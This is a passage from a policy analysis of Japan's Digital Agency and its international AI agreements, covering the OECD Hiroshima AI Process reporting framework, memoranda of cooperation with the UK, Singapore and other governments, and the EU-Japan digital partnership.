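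Finally, companies face no penalty for not taking part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the framework submitted a report in the first round. By the launch of version 2.0, 57 organisations had pledged to use it, but at least 22 of them had not published a report by 19 November. Salesforce, which has reported twice, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that transparency can be a competitive advantage. That advantage depends on customers knowing about the reports. About half of the survey's respondents were familiar with the framework, and the survey drew on professional networks where awareness is probably higher than elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues therefore suggest that governments take good reports into account when buying or funding AI.

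### Who promotes the framework in Japan

The communications ministry does most of this work. Its guide translates the questions into Japanese and explains what kind of answer each one calls for. According to its February 2026 progress report, the ministry also publishes participants' comments on its website. That month it hosted an event on the framework in New Delhi with the OECD and the Indian company Infosys, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026).

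Other Japanese public bodies have taken part in events about the framework. An official from the communications ministry opened a University of Tokyo event in July 2025 and one from the Cabinet Office closed it, according to the programme in Ema's *広島AIプロセス(HAIP)報告枠組みとは？* (2025). That November, the ministry, the Cabinet Office and the AI Safety Institute supported the university's training event on how to write a report. The institute's head of international affairs joined a panel in Washington on the framework's future in January 2026, according to Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Digital Agency does not appear among the speakers or supporters of these events.

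There is also no public evidence that the agency designed or funded the framework. Its officials may have commented on drafts in the G7 working group that oversaw the design, but the agency did not claim to have led that work.

The Digital Agency could still use the framework to report on its own AI. The G7's documents allow public bodies to take part, and version 2.0 is open to organisations that deploy AI, which the agency does by providing GENAI to government staff. No Japanese ministry or agency was on the OECD's list in November 2026. A report on GENAI would be a simple way for the Digital Agency to contribute, and would show other governments how a public body answers the same questions as the companies it buys from.

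## The Digital Agency's own agreements and dialogues with other governments

The Digital Agency also works directly with other governments through digital partnerships and memoranda of cooperation. It shares the partnerships with the communications ministry and METI, but the memoranda are its own. In 2026 it signed at least five memoranda that cover AI. These are mainly about digital government, with AI as one of several subjects, and none lists the Hiroshima AI Process among its main areas of cooperation.

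### How the two kinds of agreement work

A digital partnership covers digital policy as a whole, from undersea cables to online safety. Ministers meet about once a year and publish a joint statement.

A memorandum of cooperation is narrower and usually links the agency to one foreign body that does similar work. Ministers or their deputies sign it for a three-year term, and officials then exchange experience, often without a fixed timetable. The memorandum with GovTech, which digitalises Singapore's public sector, is more specific than some, in that the two bodies aim to review progress at least once a year, in person, by video or in writing.

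These agreements carry little force, so their value depends almost entirely on whether officials use them. The partnership with the UK and the memoranda with the UK and Singapore all rule out any legal obligation. Under the Digital Agency's *Memorandum of Cooperation* (2026) with GovTech, the two sides "may cooperate" where both agree and have the resources. Each side normally pays its own costs, and either can leave with three months' notice.

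Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Digital Agency's agreements with other governments have produced. Its *Memorandum of Cooperation* (2022) with Britain's Government Digital Service bars each side from sharing information from their joint work with anyone else, unless the other side agrees in writing or the law requires disclosure. GovTech and the agency also need each other's written consent before announcing anything about their memorandum. The small amount of public information is therefore weak evidence that little has happened.

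### The partnership with the EU

Japan and the EU launched their digital partnership at a summit in Tokyo on 12 May 2022. The agency, METI and the communications ministry lead it for Japan, and DG CONNECT, the European Commission's digital department, represents the EU. The agency and DG CONNECT are the contact points for the yearly ministerial council, according to *Future Prospects for the Japan-EU Digital Partnership* (Ikeda, 2025).

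The agency therefore has a formal role in a channel that also deals with the Hiroshima AI Process. In that presentation, Ikeda, the agency's chief director for international strategy, included a slide on the process and the first Friends Group meeting. But the contact point's job is organisational, and any of the three Japanese bodies could have supplied the council's proposals on AI.

The council held its fourth meeting in Brussels on 5 May 2026. Matsumoto Hisashi, then digital minister, chaired it with Communications Minister Hayashi, a parliamentary vice-minister from METI and Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission. (Matsumoto Takeaki, who co-chaired the Takasaki meeting in 2023, is a different politician.) The Digital Agency's *Fourth Meeting of the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council Held* lists these decisions on AI:

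- The two sides will encourage more governments and companies, including some from the Global South, to support the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process and join its Friends Group.
- They will exchange good practice on AI in the public sector.
- They will share information on AI governance and try to align their positions in bodies such as the United Nations.
- They will work to understand each other's rules on AI better.
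- They will cooperate on AI summits, including a possible summit in Japan.

The promise about the Friends Group is the closest the agency has come to making its own commitment on the Hiroshima AI Process. It has no target or deadline, though, and the communications ministry, which runs the group, would probably do most of the work. The exchange on public-sector AI is clearly within the agency's field.

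The full text, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *第4回日EUデジタルパートナーシップ閣僚級会合における共同声明* (2026), only reaffirms the two sides' commitment to sign an arrangement on AI research, innovation and safety, which they had not yet signed. The agency's English summary mentions "signing a Cooperation Arrangement" on AI, which makes it sound as if they signed it in Brussels. The full text does welcome the signing of a separate arrangement on online platforms, between the communications ministry and DG CONNECT.

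The council also decided to set up a working group on data strategy, reasoning that AI development depends on secure data flows. The group is to look for ways to make the two sides' data rules and technical systems work together, which is a practical application of DFFT.

### The ministerial partnership with the UK

Britain and Japan also have a digital partnership, separate from the agency's memorandum with GDS. Three Japanese ministers signed it: Matsumoto Takeaki, Nishimura and Kono, who chaired the Takasaki meeting the following year. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Japan-UK Digital Partnership*, the three ministers' bodies lead the partnership together, and the communications ministry coordinates. Ministers and senior officials are each meant to meet once a year.

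The text predates the Hiroshima AI Process. Its section on AI covers the OECD's and G20's AI principles, technical standards and cooperation in international bodies. Another section covers digital government and repeats the six areas of the agency's memorandum word for word or nearly so.

The ministers' third council, on 22 January 2025, showed the same split. On AI, they highlighted the two countries' AI Safety Institutes, which had taken part in a joint safety test before an international network of such institutes met in November 2024. They also noted that both countries had joined the Friends Group. The joint statement, *UK-Japan Digital Partnership* (2025), names the agency for its exchanges with GDS on government cloud services and procurement.

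In June 2026 Japan and the United Kingdom added a partnership on frontier technology. *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, lists the digital partnership among the earlier agreements behind their cooperation.

### The memorandum with the Government Digital Service

The agency's memorandum with GDS is the best example of how its own agreements work, because it has two versions and a record of meetings:

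| | 31 October 2022 | 28 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | User-centred design; procurement reform; digital skills; governance and standards; shared government services such as online payments; technology and government cloud | The same six, plus the use of AI in the public sector and cybersecurity |
| Length | Three years | Three years |
| Renewal | For three years at a time, if both sides agree in writing | Automatic, one year at a time, unless either side gives six months' notice |
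| Early exit | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |
| Legal force | None | None |

The experts had discussed both new subjects before they were added to the text. GDS specialists first came to Tokyo for the 2022 signing and held workshops with agency staff. A second round took place online in July 2024. The third, in Tokyo on 23 and 24 June 2025, also involved Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

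At that meeting, the agency presented the Japanese government's use of AI and its guideline on generative AI. The British side demonstrated tools that i.AI, the AI unit within GDS, had built for civil servants, according to the Digital Agency's *The Third Japan-UK Thematic Knowledge Sharing Sessions on Digital Government* (2025). The experts also compared digital identity systems, cloud security and projects for sharing public data. The AI clause of 2026 therefore formalized work that had already begun.

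The renewal looks routine. Digital Minister Furukawa said that the old memorandum had expired and that the two sides had used a British minister's visit to sign a new one. The visiting minister, Baroness Mackenzie, is responsible for arts and museums in the department that now includes GDS. State Minister Shiozaki Akihisa signed for Japan, according to 日本時事新聞's *デジタル庁と英GDS、行政デジタル化の協力覚書を更新 公共部門のAIとサイバー対策を追加* (2026).

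The two sides also seem to have been in no hurry to sign again. Under its terms, the 2022 memorandum expired in October 2025, a year before the new signing, unless they had extended it in writing. They had planned another expert meeting for 2026, but in early November 日本時事新聞 still reported that only three had been held. Automatic renewal should prevent another gap.

### How the other 2026 memoranda treat AI

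The agency signed four more memoranda covering AI that year:

| Partner | Date | What it covers on AI | DFFT included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs | 27 April | Good practice in digital government, with AI as one of many subjects | Yes |
| Belgium's federal public service for policy and support (BOSA) | 4 May | Putting AI to use in the public sector | Yes |
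| Singapore's GovTech | 3 August | Adoption and governance of government AI, including agents | Yes |
| Georgia's Ministry of Economy and Sustainable Development | 3 September | Good practice in emerging technologies, including AI | Yes |

The Singapore text is the most specific about AI and the only one that mentions agents. Estonia's gives AI less prominence but allows for more practical work. Under the Digital Agency's *Memorandum of Cooperation between the Republic of Estonia in the Digital Field* (2026), the two sides may run pilot projects, arrange expert visits and explore joint work in other countries. Georgia's clause is the most general. Kawasaki Hideto, the agency's parliamentary vice-minister, visited Georgia in December 2025 and later returned to sign the memorandum, according to the Digital Agency's *Signing of the Memorandum of Cooperation between Japan and Georgia* (2026).

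The memorandum with GovTech does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, and neither do the agency's summaries of the other three. However, the memorandum with Belgium, *Memorandum of Cooperation between the Federal Public Service for Policy and Support*, covers, where possible, any subject of the EU–Japan digital partnership. That partnership's council made its promise about the Friends Group a day after the memorandum was signed. BOSA and the agency could therefore work on the process together, though that is hardly the memorandum's purpose.

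All four memoranda include DFFT, the agency's main international policy. The agency evidently brings this policy into its agreements when it can, and it could also have proposed a line on the Hiroshima AI Process. The most likely reason it did not is that another ministry leads the process.

Singapore divides its work with Japan along similar lines. GovTech works with the Digital Agency on AI inside government, while IMDA, which leads several of the Friends Group's actions, works with Japan's communications ministry on AI governance. This arrangement connects specialists, but lessons from governments' own use of AI may never reach the people who write the rules for developers.

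### The guideline and GENAI as exports

The main things the agency can offer other governments are its generative AI guideline and GENAI. Under the May 2025 guideline, each ministry is to appoint a chief AI officer and assess the risks of planned uses. Ministries refer high-risk cases to an expert advisory board, and officials use checklists when they buy systems and draw up contracts.

This complements the Code of Conduct, which is addressed to developers. A government that had adopted the guideline's approach could ask its suppliers for their reports under the OECD framework and check them against its own needs. The agency presented the guideline abroad twice, to GDS in 2025 and to the G7 in 2026. In its public accounts of both occasions, it described the guideline as a product of Japanese administration and did not mention the Code or the reports.

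The plans for GENAI are more ambitious and less clear. Before the Brussels council, Matsumoto Hisashi told Virkkunen that Japan intended to extend its use to countries in the Global South. In its account of the meeting, the Digital Agency did not name any countries or give a date or budget. It also did not say whether other governments would use a service run by Japan, receive the software or only copy the design.

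A government that used a Japanese-run service would have to trust Japan with its officials' questions and documents. A government that received the software would need staff and computing power to run it. In either case, the service would have to work in the local language and comply with local rules on official information. The Friends Group would be an obvious place to look for interested governments, but the agency has not publicly proposed GENAI there.

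### AI dialogues led by other ministries

Japan has also begun separate high-level dialogues on AI, and the agency did not take part in the first. The Japanese and French leaders agreed in April 2026 to set it up, and it met in Paris on 19 June. Akahori Takeshi of the foreign ministry co-chaired it with a French counterpart. The Cabinet Office, the communications, education and defence ministries, and METI also took part for Japan, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026).

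The agenda helps explain the agency's absence. Officials discussed national AI capabilities, military and security uses, and a possible AI summit in Japan. Companies including SoftBank, Sakana AI and Preferred Networks joined for the second part. However, the agency could have contributed to the two governments' discussion of AI cooperation with the Global South, since it had told the EU about its plans for GENAI there six weeks earlier.

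Prime Minister Takaichi and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz met in Tokyo for about 30 minutes on 28 October, the day the agency renewed its memorandum with GDS. They issued a joint statement and two declarations, one on advanced technologies, as 春夏冬 reported. Takaichi then announced a Japan–Germany AI High-Level Dialogue and joint efforts towards an AI summit in Japan, according to News On Japan's *Japan and Germany Agree to Launch New AI Dialogue Framework*.

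The announcement does not make clear which ministry will lead the German dialogue. The foreign ministry is the most likely choice, since the name and the planned summit match the French arrangement. The communications ministry is another candidate. It already holds regular talks with Germany's digital ministry, and AI was on the agenda of the ninth round in Berlin, according to Telecompaper's *Japan and Germany deepen cooperation on AI, Open RAN and 6G*. Because Furukawa is minister for both AI strategy and digital affairs, the Digital Agency has a stronger case for taking part than it had in June.

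Companies are also forming their own ties. Merz brought about 30 executives, and the two sides expected to sign 33 memoranda on AI, nuclear fusion and other technologies, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, German Leaders Adopt Economic Security Declaration* (2026). These are separate from the Digital Agency's memoranda of cooperation.

### What the agreements have produced

The clearest result so far concerns digital identity. Under a separate memorandum, Japan and the EU tested whether a student's academic record could pass between their systems as a digital certificate. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, they used prototype digital wallets to confirm that the certificates could be issued, stored, presented and checked across borders. The trial showed that the method works under different rules and technology, but students cannot yet use it as a regular service.

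The talks with GDS may also have influenced how Japanese authorities buy software. The two sides discussed online marketplaces for public procurement in 2024 and 2025, and the Digital Agency (2026) now describes a catalogue site that connects local governments with suppliers of cloud software. The agency was already preparing its marketplace when it presented the project to GDS in 2024, so it is hard to tell how much British advice influenced the site.

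The agency has fewer results to show on AI. At the June 2025 session with GDS, each side saw what the other had built, but there is no public evidence that either adopted a tool or changed a rule as a result. The EU exchange on public-sector AI and the export of GENAI were still plans when the agency announced them in May 2026, and the newest memorandum is only weeks old. The EU and Japan will review their progress at the council's next meeting, in Tokyo in 2027.
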